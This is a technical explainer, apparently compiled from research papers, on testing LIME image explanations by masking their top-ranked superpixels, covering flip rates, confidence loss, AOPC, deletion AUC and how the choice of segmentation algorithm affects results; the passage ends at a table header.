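# Testing LIME image explanations by removing their top superpixels

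## How LIME explains an image and how the removal test checks it

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as 0.90 for "lion", 0.04 for "leopard" and small probabilities for the rest. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. The picture is a grid of pixels, each represented by a few numbers for colour. The classifier is usually a neural network with millions of parameters, and nobody can read those parameters as a list of reasons for a prediction.

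LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) partly explains an image classifier's output after the fact. It divides the picture into patches and scores each patch by how much it supported the class in question. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method for text as well as images. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only has to run the classifier and doesn't need access to its internals. "Local" means that the scores apply to one picture and its near variants, and may be quite wrong for another picture.

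LIME explains an image classifier's prediction by highlighting a few patches of the image. The common but crude way to check whether the classifier's output depended on those patches is to cover them and run the classifier again.

### From picture to weights

*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, which the network ResNet50 classifies correctly with a probability of 99.49%. LIME first divides the photograph into 84 superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and treats each one as a feature that is either present or removed. Using single pixels as features would produce tens of thousands of weights for a picture of ordinary size, too many for a reader to take in. By default, LIME creates the superpixels with Quickshift, an algorithm that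 groups pixels that are close in both colour and position.

This first step limits what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The sepia covers the whole image, so no list of present and absent superpixels can explain the prediction.

Next, LIME makes many altered copies of the picture, 1,000 by default. *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) gives the most exact account of this step. In each copy, LIME paints over each superpixel independently with probability 1/2, by default using the superpixel's own average colour. The 2016 paper used grey, and the software also accepts a fixed colour such as black. A list of ones and zeros, $z_i$, records which superpixels are still visible in copy $i$. LIME runs the classifier on each copy and stores $y_i$, the probability that the classifier gives to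 the class being explained.

Some copies resemble the original more than others, and LIME counts the closer ones more heavily. The weight of copy $i$ comes from a proximity kernel:

$$\pi_i=\exp\left(-\frac{D(\mathbf{1},z_i)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of all ones, which stands for the intact picture; $D$ is a distance between the two lists; and $\nu$, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. The default distance is the cosine distance, which in this case equals one minus the square root of the share of superpixels still visible, and the default width is 0.25. With those settings a copy that hides a tenth of its superpixels gets a weight of 0.98, a copy that hides half gets 0.50, and a copy that hides nine tenths gets 0.02. Only the number of hidden superpixels counts, not their position. (The 2016 paper has a slightly different kernel, with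 ordinary straight-line distance for images and $\sigma^2$ where the formula above has $2\nu^2$.)

LIME then fits a linear model to the results by weighted least squares. It looks for the numbers $\beta_0,\dots,\beta_d$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Bigl(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j^2$$

where $n$ is the number of copies, $d$ is the number of superpixels, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if copy $i$ shows superpixel $j$ and 0 if it does not. The constant $\beta_0$ is the model's output when every superpixel is hidden, and $\beta_j$ is the LIME weight of superpixel $j$. The last term is a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. Its strength $\lambda$ is 1 by default, and with 1,000 copies and about 100 superpixels Garreau and Mardaoui treat it as negligible. The fitted linear model is the surrogate model: a stand-in for the classifier, good only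 near this one picture, but simple enough to read.

Finally, the software highlights the superpixels with the largest positive weights, usually five. The user chooses this number, and Rashid and colleagues point out that LIME has no rule for choosing it. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed ten when they ran LIME on a photograph to which Google's Inception network assigned probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". LIME computes a separate set of weights for each class. For "electric guitar", the highlighted area included the fretboard, which makes it easier to see how the network could mistake an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

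Garreau and Mardaoui show that when LIME uses many copies and a kernel so wide that all copies count equally, a superpixel's weight is the classifier's average probability over copies that show it, minus the average over copies that hide it. If the class averages 0.7 with the bird's head visible and 0.4 with the head painted over, the head's weight is 0.3. But the copies being averaged are badly damaged. With 84 superpixels, each shown or hidden by a fair coin flip, about 95% of the copies show between 33 and 51 of them. Rashid and colleagues complain that the "local" neighbourhood of the original therefore contains almost nothing close to it.

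### The removal test

The top-k removal test takes the ranking that LIME produces and acts on it:

1. Run the classifier on the intact picture, and note the predicted class and its probability.
2. Run LIME for that class and rank the superpixels by LIME weight.
3. Mask the *k* superpixels with the highest weights.
4. Run the classifier on the masked picture. Note whether the predicted class has changed (a flip) and how far the probability of the original class has fallen (the confidence loss).

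If the prediction depended on these regions, removing them should change it. If the classifier still predicts "indigo bunting" at 99% without the top five superpixels, it did not need them. A user who took them for the basis of the prediction would then have a false or, at best, incomplete understanding of it, since the rest of the image may contain enough similar evidence.

Removing features is a natural way to check a linear surrogate, because each weight predicts how much the classifier's output will change when its feature is removed. A blog post in LIME's code repository, also hosted on uithub, interprets the weights this way. In its example, a classifier gives an email a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words should leave a probability of about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the post reports that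 it does. The removal test on images is less strict, since it requires only that the predicted class change or its probability fall sharply, not that the probability fall by the predicted amount.

The removal test is mostly not circular, even though LIME also got its weights by masking superpixels. In the bunting photograph, the chance that a random copy hides five or fewer of the 84 superpixels is about two in a billion billion, so LIME will practically never have tried the picture with only its top five masked. The test therefore checks whether weights fitted to half-hidden pictures extrapolate to a nearly whole one. However, if LIME and the test fill the masked superpixels with the same colour, and the classifier reacts to that colour itself (missingness bias), the same error affects both the weights and the test result, and the test will not reveal it.

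Removing parts of a picture in order of importance is slightly older than LIME. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015), posted five months before the LIME paper, used this method to compare heatmaps without relying on human judgement. A heatmap colours a picture by how much each location mattered. The procedure, "most relevant first", goes down a heatmap's ranking, overwrites a square of 9 × 9 pixels at each location with random values, and tracks the classifier's score after each step. It generalises an earlier test that flipped single black-or-white pixels. Samek and colleagues ran it for 100 steps, enough to overwrite 15.7% of a picture, on 5,040 pictures from each of three datasets, and compared each heatmap with a random order of removal. On one dataset a gradient-based heatmap did worse than random, so the test meets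 the minimum requirement of being able to expose a poor explanation. The LIME version removes superpixels of uneven size instead of equal squares, and often removes the top *k* all at once instead of in a long sequence.

Ribeiro and colleagues instead tested LIME on text classifiers trained to use at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. With a deep image network, the superpixels that matter aren't known in advance, which is a large part of the appeal of removal. They did use removal in a rival method, which deleted the most influential words one after another until the prediction changed. This method did badly on decision trees, because deleting a single word often left the prediction unchanged even when the tree was using that word. The same can happen with superpixels, so an unchanged prediction after removal is weaker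 evidence against an explanation than it seems.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and fit

The removal test is meant to measure faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches what the model's output depends on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness more strictly, as how well an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to humans. Masking superpixels directly tests what the output depends on, but gives only indirect evidence about the reasoning that produces it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions.

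The best-known LIME example shows that an explanation can be faithful to a classifier and still be very implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. For a husky that the classifier mistook for a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. This is an absurd account of what makes an animal a wolf, but it correctly describes how the classifier works. The explanations were also useful, since 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier before seeing them and 3 did afterwards.

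An explanation that looks right but misrepresents the model is more worrying. If it highlights the animal's face, it will please nearly everyone, even when the classifier is relying on snow. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model made the prediction, and they suggest that this may be the worst outcome. User studies can't detect this problem. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) ran one for their own variant of LIME in *Beyond Pixels*, and added quantitative measures because explanations that people find intuitive may not reflect how the model operates. Samek and colleagues likewise warn that a correct heatmap need not highlight the object. A handwritten 3 differs from an 8 partly because it lacks strokes on the left, so blank paper can be important evidence.

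Faithfulness also depends on the model being explained. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained several networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images, then explained the predictions with LIME and two other methods. Networks that predicted the ratings about equally well generally produced explanations that agreed only weakly. Unreliable explanation methods could have caused this, but retraining the same kind of network from a new random start typically gave similar maps, which makes it more likely that the networks were using different parts of the images. If so, there is no single correct set of superpixels for a picture, and the removal test has to be run on the same classifier that the explanation is for.

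The surrogate's goodness of fit is also distinct from the faithfulness of the explanation in the sense used above. The two are easy to confuse because the 2016 paper describes its loss function as a measure of how "unfaithful" the surrogate is to the classifier near the picture. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, and LIME's software returns it alongside the weights. But $R^2$ describes the fit on the sampled copies, most of which hide about half the picture, so it does not establish what will happen when five particular superpixels are removed from an otherwise whole picture.

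Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured both the surrogate's fit and the effect of removal for a classifier of scanned documents, using nine ways of dividing the page. For removal they used the area under the deletion curve, which plots the class probability as regions are removed in order of rank; a lower score is better. The division with the best fit, an $R^2$ of 0.571, treated each block of text as a region and the rest of the page as one more. It had the worst deletion score of the nine, 0.359. Text blocks alone had almost the same fit, 0.557, and the best deletion score, 0.031. These scores are not strictly comparable, because a single step removes more of the page under some divisions than under others, and the reported spreads are wide. Even so, if fit were a good guide to the removal test, two divisions with such similar fits should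 not have deletion scores that differ more than tenfold. Quickshift had a mediocre fit, 0.389, but the second-best deletion score, 0.073. This can happen because the removal test uses only the order of the regions, and a surrogate's weights can be the wrong size but still put the right regions at the top.

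## Measuring flips and confidence loss

To judge LIME, a tester has to combine the flips and confidence losses from many pictures. Tan writes in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* that removing features is the most popular way to assess explanations. However, researchers score it in half a dozen ways, and the scores can conflict even for one picture.

### Two invented images

Suppose a classifier gives image A a probability of 0.82 for "dog". Masking the superpixel with the highest LIME weight lowers that to 0.55, masking the second as well lowers it to 0.38, and masking the third lowers it to 0.20. The prediction flips to "cat" after the second removal, when "cat" has a probability of 0.41.

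The top two classes are much closer for image B. The classifier assigns 0.36 to "dog" and 0.34 to "cat", and the rest is spread over many other classes. Masking the top superpixel lowers "dog" to 0.33 and leaves "cat" at 0.34, so the prediction flips to "cat" with a confidence loss of only 0.03.

A flip depends on how close the runner-up class was as well as on what the removed superpixel contributed. With *k* = 1, confidence loss is therefore the better measure for A and B. Removing the superpixel in A did more to the output, lowering confidence by 0.27, whereas almost any small disturbance might have flipped B. Counting flips would lead a tester to the opposite conclusion, that LIME found the decisive superpixel in B and missed it in A.

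Confidence loss can also mislead, because a large loss may change nothing a user would notice. An image whose dog score drops from 0.99 to 0.70 is still classified as a dog. Over these two images at *k* = 1, the flip rate is 50% and the mean confidence loss is 0.15, but these averages don't show that the flip occurred in one image and most of the loss in the other.

### The scores

Write $p_c(x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$ on picture $x$, and $\hat c(x)$ for the class it ranks first. Let $x^{(k)}$ be the picture with its top *k* superpixels masked, and let $c_i=\hat c(x_i)$ be the prediction for the intact picture $i$. Over $N$ pictures,

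$$\text{flip rate}(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat c(x_i^{(k)})\neq c_i\bigr]$$

$$\text{mean confidence loss}(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(p_{c_i}(x_i)-p_{c_i}(x_i^{(k)})\Bigr)$$

where the bracket in the first formula counts 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise. The same count goes by other names. *Soft Local Completeness* uses it as the "Deletion Check" on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with five removable parts.

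The second formula keeps the class fixed. *AgroXAI*, which tests explanations of a plant-disease classifier, always scores the class predicted on the unmasked image. If a tester tracked the highest probability regardless of class, an image that went from 0.90 "dog" to 0.90 "cat" would show no loss of confidence. The sign of the change also matters. Tan's score for comparing explanations uses the absolute change in confidence, which suits its purpose, but in a removal test it would give LIME credit when masking a supposedly supportive superpixel made the classifier more confident.

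Both scores need a fixed *k*. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which comes from the step-by-step test of Samek and colleagues, averages the loss over a whole run of removals up to some maximum $L$:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Bigl(p_c(x)-p_c(x^{(k)})\Bigr)$$

The tester then averages over images. For image A with $L=3$, the losses are 0, 0.27, 0.44 and 0.62, so AOPC is 1.33/4, or about 0.33. The first term is always zero. Omitting it and dividing by three would give 0.44 for the same removals, so two published values are comparable only if both papers include the first term or both omit it.

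Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the deletion AUC in *RISE*. It is the area under the deletion curve, which plots the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed. In their goldfish example, if the explanation has found the pixels that matter, the "goldfish" probability should drop sharply early on and leave little area under the curve. *Soft Local Completeness* removes 5% of the pixels at each step. With superpixels, each step can remove whole regions instead.

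AOPC and deletion AUC carry nearly the same information, because AOPC equals the starting probability minus the average height of the curve. But they can disagree when starting probabilities differ. Joining image A's four points with straight lines gives an average height of 0.48. If two further removals left image B's "dog" probability at 0.33, its average height would be about 0.34, a better deletion score than A's, even though removal had hardly any effect. B's AOPC would be a poor 0.02. The starting probabilities cancel out when comparing two explanation methods on the same classifier and images, but not when comparing classifiers, where a low deletion AUC may partly reflect a classifier that was never confident.

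Studies that report both flips and confidence loss for LIME's top few superpixels are hard to find. A closely related 2026 paper, *A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification*, reports only confidence loss, and for pixels instead of superpixels. It masked the 78 highest-ranked pixels, a tenth of each picture, in 200 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The average drop in the predicted class's probability was 0.301 for LIME. It was 0.327 for Integrated Gradients, which uses the network's gradients, and 0.352 for SHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution across many combinations of features.

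The spread of the losses is more interesting than the ranking. LIME's mean confidence loss was 0.301, with a standard deviation of 0.421. If no picture gained confidence, the largest standard deviation possible with that mean would be 0.459. So the losses were probably close to all-or-nothing, with many pictures barely affected, about a third losing nearly all their confidence, and few losing close to the mean. A flip rate would have shown this clearly.

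With spreads that wide, a gap of 0.05 between SHAP and LIME is also weak evidence that SHAP is better. A better comparison takes the difference between the two methods on each picture, which removes the variation between easy and hard pictures. *CASE* (2025) does this with a paired t-test on the confidence losses of competing methods.

### The model's prediction or the true label

Some testers report accuracy after removal, which is the share of masked pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. Because this measure compares the new prediction with the true label rather than with the classifier's earlier prediction, it can differ from the share of pictures that did not flip.

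A flip doesn't lower accuracy when the classifier's original answer was wrong. For example, one classifier mistook a husky for a wolf because of the snow. If masking the snow changed the answer to "husky", LIME would pass the test and accuracy would rise. If the answer changed to "fox" instead, that would also count as a flip, but accuracy would stay the same.

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly. Masking flips the predictions for 40 of those 80 and for 10 of the 20 errors, with 6 of those 10 changing to the right label. The flip rate is 50%, but accuracy falls by only 34 points, from 80% to 46%, so reading that drop as the share of changed predictions would understate it by about a third. On the 80 correct pictures alone, the flip rate and the accuracy after masking always add up to 100%, which is one good reason to restrict the test to them.

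Confidence loss can also be measured for either the predicted class or the true one, and *Soft Local Completeness* reports some of its curves for both. A removal test of LIME has to use the class that LIME explained. Weights computed for "wolf" don't show which removals will lower confidence in "husky", and masking the snow might well raise it.

The restriction also matters when comparing classifiers. A weak classifier might rely on a few crude cues, so removing a handful of pixels would destroy its prediction and make its explanations look unusually faithful. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) checked for this with pixel heatmaps on semiconductor wafer maps. It repeated its test on the 140 of 198 images that four types of network all classified correctly. The best network still had the lowest mean deletion AUC, at 0.216 against 0.452 to 0.554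 for the others, so differences in accuracy don't explain the gap.

However, the restriction excludes the model's errors, which are often the predictions that people most want explained. It makes sense to report these separately, counting a flip when the prediction changes from the model's original wrong answer.

### When a rival class rises

Selvaraj, Veloso and Rosenthal (2018), in *Classifier-Based Evaluation of Image Feature Importance*, point out that any flip is ambiguous. If altering a picture changes the answer from "dog" to "cat", the classifier may have lost its evidence for a dog, or it may have found new evidence for a cat. The removal test is meant to detect only the first.

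Confidence loss doesn't escape this problem, because probabilities must add up to one. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, the logit $s_c$, and then usually converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Every class's logit appears in the softmax denominator, so the probability of "dog" can fall even if its logit stays the same. Consider a classifier with two classes and logits of 2.0 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", which give "dog" a probability of 0.88. That probability drops to 0.38 if masking a superpixel lowers the dog logit to −0.5, but also if masking leaves the dog logit at 2.0 and raises the cat logit to 2.5. The flip and the confidence loss are the same in both cases, although in the second the superpixel had not been raising the dog logit.

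If removing a superpixel raises the score for "cat", the superpixel may have held evidence against "cat", which would be a real finding about the classifier. Or the patch that replaced it may have looked like part of a cat. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a similar problem with the reverse procedure, which adds pixels to a blank canvas. If the visible region happens to be oval, the classifier may label it a balloon.

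Probabilities near 1 also change little even when the logits change a lot. With two classes, a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 and a fall from 0.60 to 0.13 both correspond to a drop of about 2.3 in the gap between the logits, but the confidence losses are 0.009 and 0.47. A removal test on a very confident classifier can therefore show almost no confidence loss even though the masked superpixels contributed substantially to the prediction.

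For these reasons it helps to record logits as well. In another of its tests, the FunnyBirds protocol removes one body part at a time, records how far the class's logit falls, and checks whether the parts that caused the biggest falls also rank highest in the explanation. But a single logit can mislead too, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A mask that lowers "dog", "cat" and every other class by 2 does not affect the prediction. The gap between the logits of the original class and the highest-scoring other class is a better measure, since the prediction flips exactly when that gap goes below zero. Reporting both logits alongside the gap shows which of them moved.

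### How many superpixels to remove

Setting *k* = 5 matches LIME's usual display of five superpixels, but a prediction need not depend on exactly five regions. Nearly every prediction will flip if *k* is large enough, whatever the ranking, because little of the image is left. When *k* is too small, the prediction may not flip even if the ranking is good, because the remaining superpixels can carry the same evidence.

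The second problem is severe in satellite and aerial pictures. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) notes that a land-use class such as forest may fill much of the frame. If the mask covers less area than the class does, enough forest may remain visible to keep the classifier's confidence unchanged. Animals in photographs can more often be identified by a unique feature, such as a silhouette or a face. A low flip rate at *k* = 5 therefore means something different for forests than for dogs. Five superpixels may also be too few for the opposite test, which shows the classifier only LIME's top superpixels. In *MOXIE* (2026), a study of medical images, showing only the top five changed the classifier's confidence by more than 0.9 in 76–80% of images.

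Testers can also fix the area removed instead of the number of regions. *CASE* masks the top 5% of each picture, and *AgroXAI* uses 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the pixels in an area of the leaf. This stops a method from scoring well just by picking large regions, but whole superpixels rarely add up to exactly 5%, so the tester must split one or accept some variation in the area removed.

Testing several sizes takes little extra work and shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* did this for its wafer maps. For a small vision transformer, removing the top 5%, 10% and 20% of pixels lowered confidence by 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59. The first 5% caused most of the loss, as it should when the ranking is good. For ResNet, a convolutional network, the losses stayed between 0.03 and 0.14, so the transformer lost more at every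 size. The study used a different kind of heatmap for each network, so the gap reflects the pairing of network and heatmap. Testers should choose *k* before seeing the results, because afterwards they can usually find a value that makes the explanation look good.

A superpixel with a negative weight counts against the class, so masking it should raise the probability. Re Depaolini and Hasson interpret their LIME maps to mean that masking such a region increases the authenticity rating the network predicts. Many published LIME pictures include regions with negative weights. *SLICE* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) shows the five most positive and five most negative superpixels for a cat that the network labelled "Egyptian cat" with a probability of only 0.45. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) displays the top ten superpixels by absolute weight, so a strongly negative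 one can come first. Ranking by absolute weight is reasonable for showing which regions had influence, but in a removal test it would mix superpixels whose removal should lower the probability with others whose removal should raise it, and the effects would partly cancel.

Ranking by signed weight avoids this until the positive superpixels run out. Suppose LIME divides a simple picture into a handful of regions and the five highest weights are 0.20, 0.08, 0.03, −0.02 and −0.06. According to the surrogate model, removing the three positive superpixels should lower the probability by 0.31, but removing all five should lower it by only 0.23. Always removing five therefore weakens the test, while dropping such pictures would bias the sample towards pictures with widely spread evidence. It is probably best to remove only the positive superpixels, report how many there were, and have any random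 control remove the same number from each picture.

### The smallest set that flips the prediction

A tester can also look for the smallest *k* that flips the prediction, instead of fixing *k* in advance. When superpixels are removed in the order LIME ranks them, the prediction flips after two for image A and after one for image B. But a different set of superpixels might flip a prediction with fewer removals than LIME's ranking requires.

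Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, search for such sets directly. They look for a set $E$ of superpixels that satisfies two conditions:

$$\hat c(x\setminus E)\neq c\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat c(x\setminus E')=c\ \text{ for every proper subset } E'\subset E$$

Here $x\setminus E$ is the picture with the superpixels in $E$ masked. The first condition requires that masking $E$ flip the prediction, and the second requires that masking only part of $E$ not flip it. A set that meets the second condition is called irreducible, but it need not be the smallest set that flips the prediction. If masking an ear and a paw together flips the prediction but masking either one alone does not, the pair is irreducible, even if masking only the nose would also have flipped it.

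The SEDC algorithm first masks each superpixel alone. If none flips the prediction, it takes the set that lowered the probability most, tries adding each remaining superpixel in turn, and repeats this until the prediction flips. In a chihuahua picture divided into 37 superpixels, masking two near the nose changed the prediction to "French bulldog". Finding a pair this way takes at least 73 runs of the classifier, 37 for single superpixels and 36 for pairs. Finding a set of five would take at least 175, whereas trying every set of up to five would take 510,415. SEDC can miss a smaller solution, but in 96 of 100 cat pictures, no smaller part of the set it found would also flip the prediction. In two pictures, a smaller part would. In the other two, with sets of 16 and 23 superpixels, the check exceeded its 15-second limit.

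Vermeire and Martens then gave LIME the same number of superpixels that SEDC had needed for each cat picture, and ran LIME ten times per picture. Masking LIME's choices flipped the prediction 48.7% of the time, against 61.9% for SHAP. SEDC scored 100% by design, because it searches until it gets a flip. The test is also hard on LIME, since so few superpixels leave little room for a wrong choice. Still, in about half the trials, masking LIME's top superpixels didn't change the prediction, even though masking another set of the same size would have. Vermeire and Martens conclude that LIME finds superpixels that support the predicted class but don't necessarily separate it from other classes. For the chihuahua, every LIME run picked part of the cheek.

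A flip can also be a change between very similar classes. Vermeire and Martens used a classifier with 1,001 categories, including separate ones for similar animals, so a change from one kind of cat to another would count as much as a change from cat to teapot. A second version of their algorithm lets the user name the class that the prediction must change to. They ran it on 2,121 misclassified pictures with the correct label as the target, and within 15 seconds per picture it found a set of superpixels whose removal produced that label for 86% of them. For a revolver misclassified as a pencil sharpener, the set contained the revolver's cylinder. The failures were often pictures with two defensible labels, such as a computer mouse on a desk that the classifier had labelled "desktop computer". In one of these, the classifier did not predict "mouse" even when the mouse was the only thing left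 in the picture.

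## How the division into superpixels affects the result

Every score so far is based on a count of superpixels, which have no fixed size. Vermeire and Martens changed a classifier's prediction from chihuahua to French bulldog by masking two of 37 superpixels, but another segmentation algorithm might have covered the same patch of nose with one superpixel or with six. LIME lets the user choose the algorithm, and testers often treat that choice as a technical detail.

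### Five ways to divide a picture

Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation algorithm, treats each pixel as a point in a space with five dimensions, three for colour and two for position. It links each pixel to a nearby one in a denser part of that space, and pixels whose links lead to the same density peak form a superpixel. The user can adjust a kernel size and a maximum distance, but can't directly set the number of superpixels.

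SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) starts from a requested number. It spreads that many centres over the picture in a regular grid with spacing $S$, assigns each pixel to the closest centre nearby, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats. The distance combines a colour difference $d_c$ and a spatial distance $d_s$:

$$D=\sqrt{d_c^2+\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2m^2}$$

A high value of the compactness setting $m$ gives tidy, roughly square superpixels, and a low value lets them follow colour.

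The Felzenszwalb algorithm treats pixels as nodes in a graph and weights each link between neighbouring pixels by how much they differ. It merges regions when the difference across their border is small compared with the variation inside them. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) notes that the resulting superpixels are usually very irregular in size and shape.

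Watershed treats the picture as a landscape in which sharp changes of brightness are ridges. It floods the landscape from a set of starting points, and the boundaries between superpixels form where the floods meet. A "compact" version also uses the distance from each starting point, which makes the superpixels more even in size.

Segment Anything (SAM) is a neural network trained to outline objects. Given a point in a picture, it returns a mask of whatever is there. DSEG-LIME, a method by Knab and colleagues, divides a whole picture by prompting SAM with a grid of 32 points per side. The masks overlap, since SAM may outline both a car and its door, so DSEG-LIME arranges them in a tree and keeps the largest objects by default. It also drops masks under 500 pixels and adds any leftover area to the nearest segment. A later version of SAM, *SAM 3* (2025), also accepts short noun phrases or example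 images as prompts.

None of the five takes the classifier into account. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) complain in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* that SLIC and Felzenszwalb depend too much on edges in the image. In their examples, Felzenszwalb uses superpixels for details such as a car's door handle, and SLIC cuts open water around a ship into a grid.

### The top three superpixels are not a fixed dose

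Masking the top three superpixels removes 30% of a picture divided into 10 equal superpixels, but only 3% of one divided into 100. If the flip rate is higher with 10 superpixels, the only reason may be that the test masked ten times as much of the picture.

Real studies differ less than that, but still by a lot. Garreau and Mardaoui found that Quickshift produced about 60 superpixels per photograph on average, so five of average size cover about 8% of the picture. Knab and colleagues worked with about 21 segments, so three of average size cover 14%. Removing the top three in their study therefore removes more of the picture than removing the top five under LIME's defaults.

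The superpixels at the top of LIME's ranking may not be of average size, either. For a classifier that simply adds up pixel values, each multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda_u$, Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the LIME weight of superpixel $j$ is

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\,(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u)$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the superpixel, $\xi_u$ is the value of pixel $u$, and $\bar\xi_u$ is the value that replaces it. Because this is a sum and not an average, a region four times as large gets four times the weight if its pixels matter equally. Ranking by weight therefore favours large superpixels, and the top *k* can easily cover more of the picture than *k* typical ones.

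The formula is still informative for neural networks, even though they are not linear. Garreau and Mardaoui applied it to linear approximations of three ImageNet networks and compared the resulting top five superpixels with LIME's. The overlap (the number of shared superpixels divided by the number on either list) was 0.35 to 0.43, compared with 0.05 for a random choice.

Very fine superpixels are a problem when LIME masks each one with its own average colour. The smaller and more uniform a superpixel is, the closer that average is to the original pixels, and the less the mask removes. If each superpixel were a single pixel, masking would leave the image unchanged.

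### Segments that are too coarse or too fine

When a superpixel contains both an object and its background, masking it can change the prediction without showing which of them the classifier used. For example, Quickshift could plausibly put a husky's white leg in the same superpixel as the snow behind it, because the colours match. If masking that superpixel changes the prediction, the classifier may have been using the leg, the snow or both. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lists this merging of different objects among LIME's weaknesses, and argues that segmentation with an expert's help does better when objects are noisy or partly covered. A tester could split the husky superpixel by hand and mask the leg and the snow separately.

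The ambiguity remains even when the classifier is used to draw the boundaries. Boubekki and colleagues cluster the network's internal activations, so each segment groups pixels that the network represents similarly. In a photograph of a person beside a car, some of the segments contain both the person and the wheels. They consider this sensible because the dataset has no class for people, so separating the person from the wheels would do little to help the network classify images. But if masking such a segment changed the predicted class, the change would still be attributed to the person as well as the wheels.

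Segments that are too fine cause the opposite problem. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives "dog" a probability of 0.80, of which the face contributes 0.40. If the face is one superpixel, masking it lowers "dog" to 0.40 and the prediction flips. If the face is split into ten superpixels that contribute 0.04 each, masking the top five only lowers "dog" to 0.60. The prediction doesn't flip until the eighth is masked, so LIME would fail the test at *k* = 5 even if it had ranked all ten correctly.

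This example assumes that the effects of the pieces add up. Garreau and Mardaoui also study a classifier that outputs 1 if it detects a complete shape and 0 otherwise. When the shape falls across *p* superpixels, each gets a LIME weight of about $1/2^{p-1}$, so four pieces get 0.125 each. Yet masking any one of them breaks the shape and lowers the output from 1 to 0. Even with fine segments, removing the top superpixels therefore flips the prediction if they include at least one piece of the shape. With ten pieces, it becomes doubtful that LIME would rank any of them near the top, since each weight would be about 0.002 and the sampling error could easily be larger.

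LIME has lost evidence in this way on real scanned documents. Telnoff and colleagues explained a ResNet-50 trained on RVL-CDIP, which contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. Many of the pages carry printed identification codes that differ by category, and earlier work had shown that networks exploit them. When each block of text was a segment, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of 60 sampled pages. With SLIC superpixels, LIME put the code in its top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39, so a removal test with SLIC and *k* = 5 would have left it in place.

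Telnoff and colleagues blame superpixels that merge the small code with blank paper and so dilute the code's importance. That may be only part of the reason. If a superpixel's weight is the sum of its pixels' effects, adding irrelevant paper shouldn't lower it, unless painting the paper black has its own effect. Splitting the code between several superpixels would lower the weight, and so would the extra noise from estimating many weights at once.

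### What happens when testers change the segmentation

Schallner and colleagues compared superpixel algorithms in an early study from 2019, although not with a removal test. They trained a network to detect malaria in images of blood cells and measured how well LIME's top superpixel overlapped with the area people had marked as relevant. Over 85 correctly detected infections, the mean overlap was 0.52 for default Quickshift, 0.86 for Felzenszwalb, 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for compact watershed. Quickshift with better settings reached 0.89, so most of its disadvantage came from the default settings. However, they had tuned the settings to maximise this same overlap, which inflates the scores of all the tuned versions. Overlap with human markings also measures the plausibility of an explanation, not its faithfulness to the network.

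Knab and colleagues ran a flip test on 100 ImageNet photographs. They adjusted the four conventional algorithms to produce about as many segments as SAM. In each picture, they masked up to three segments with weights well above average. The table gives the number of predictions that flipped under standard LIME. The number in brackets is their compactness score, which appears to be the share of the picture that the explanation covers.

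| Network | SAM | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
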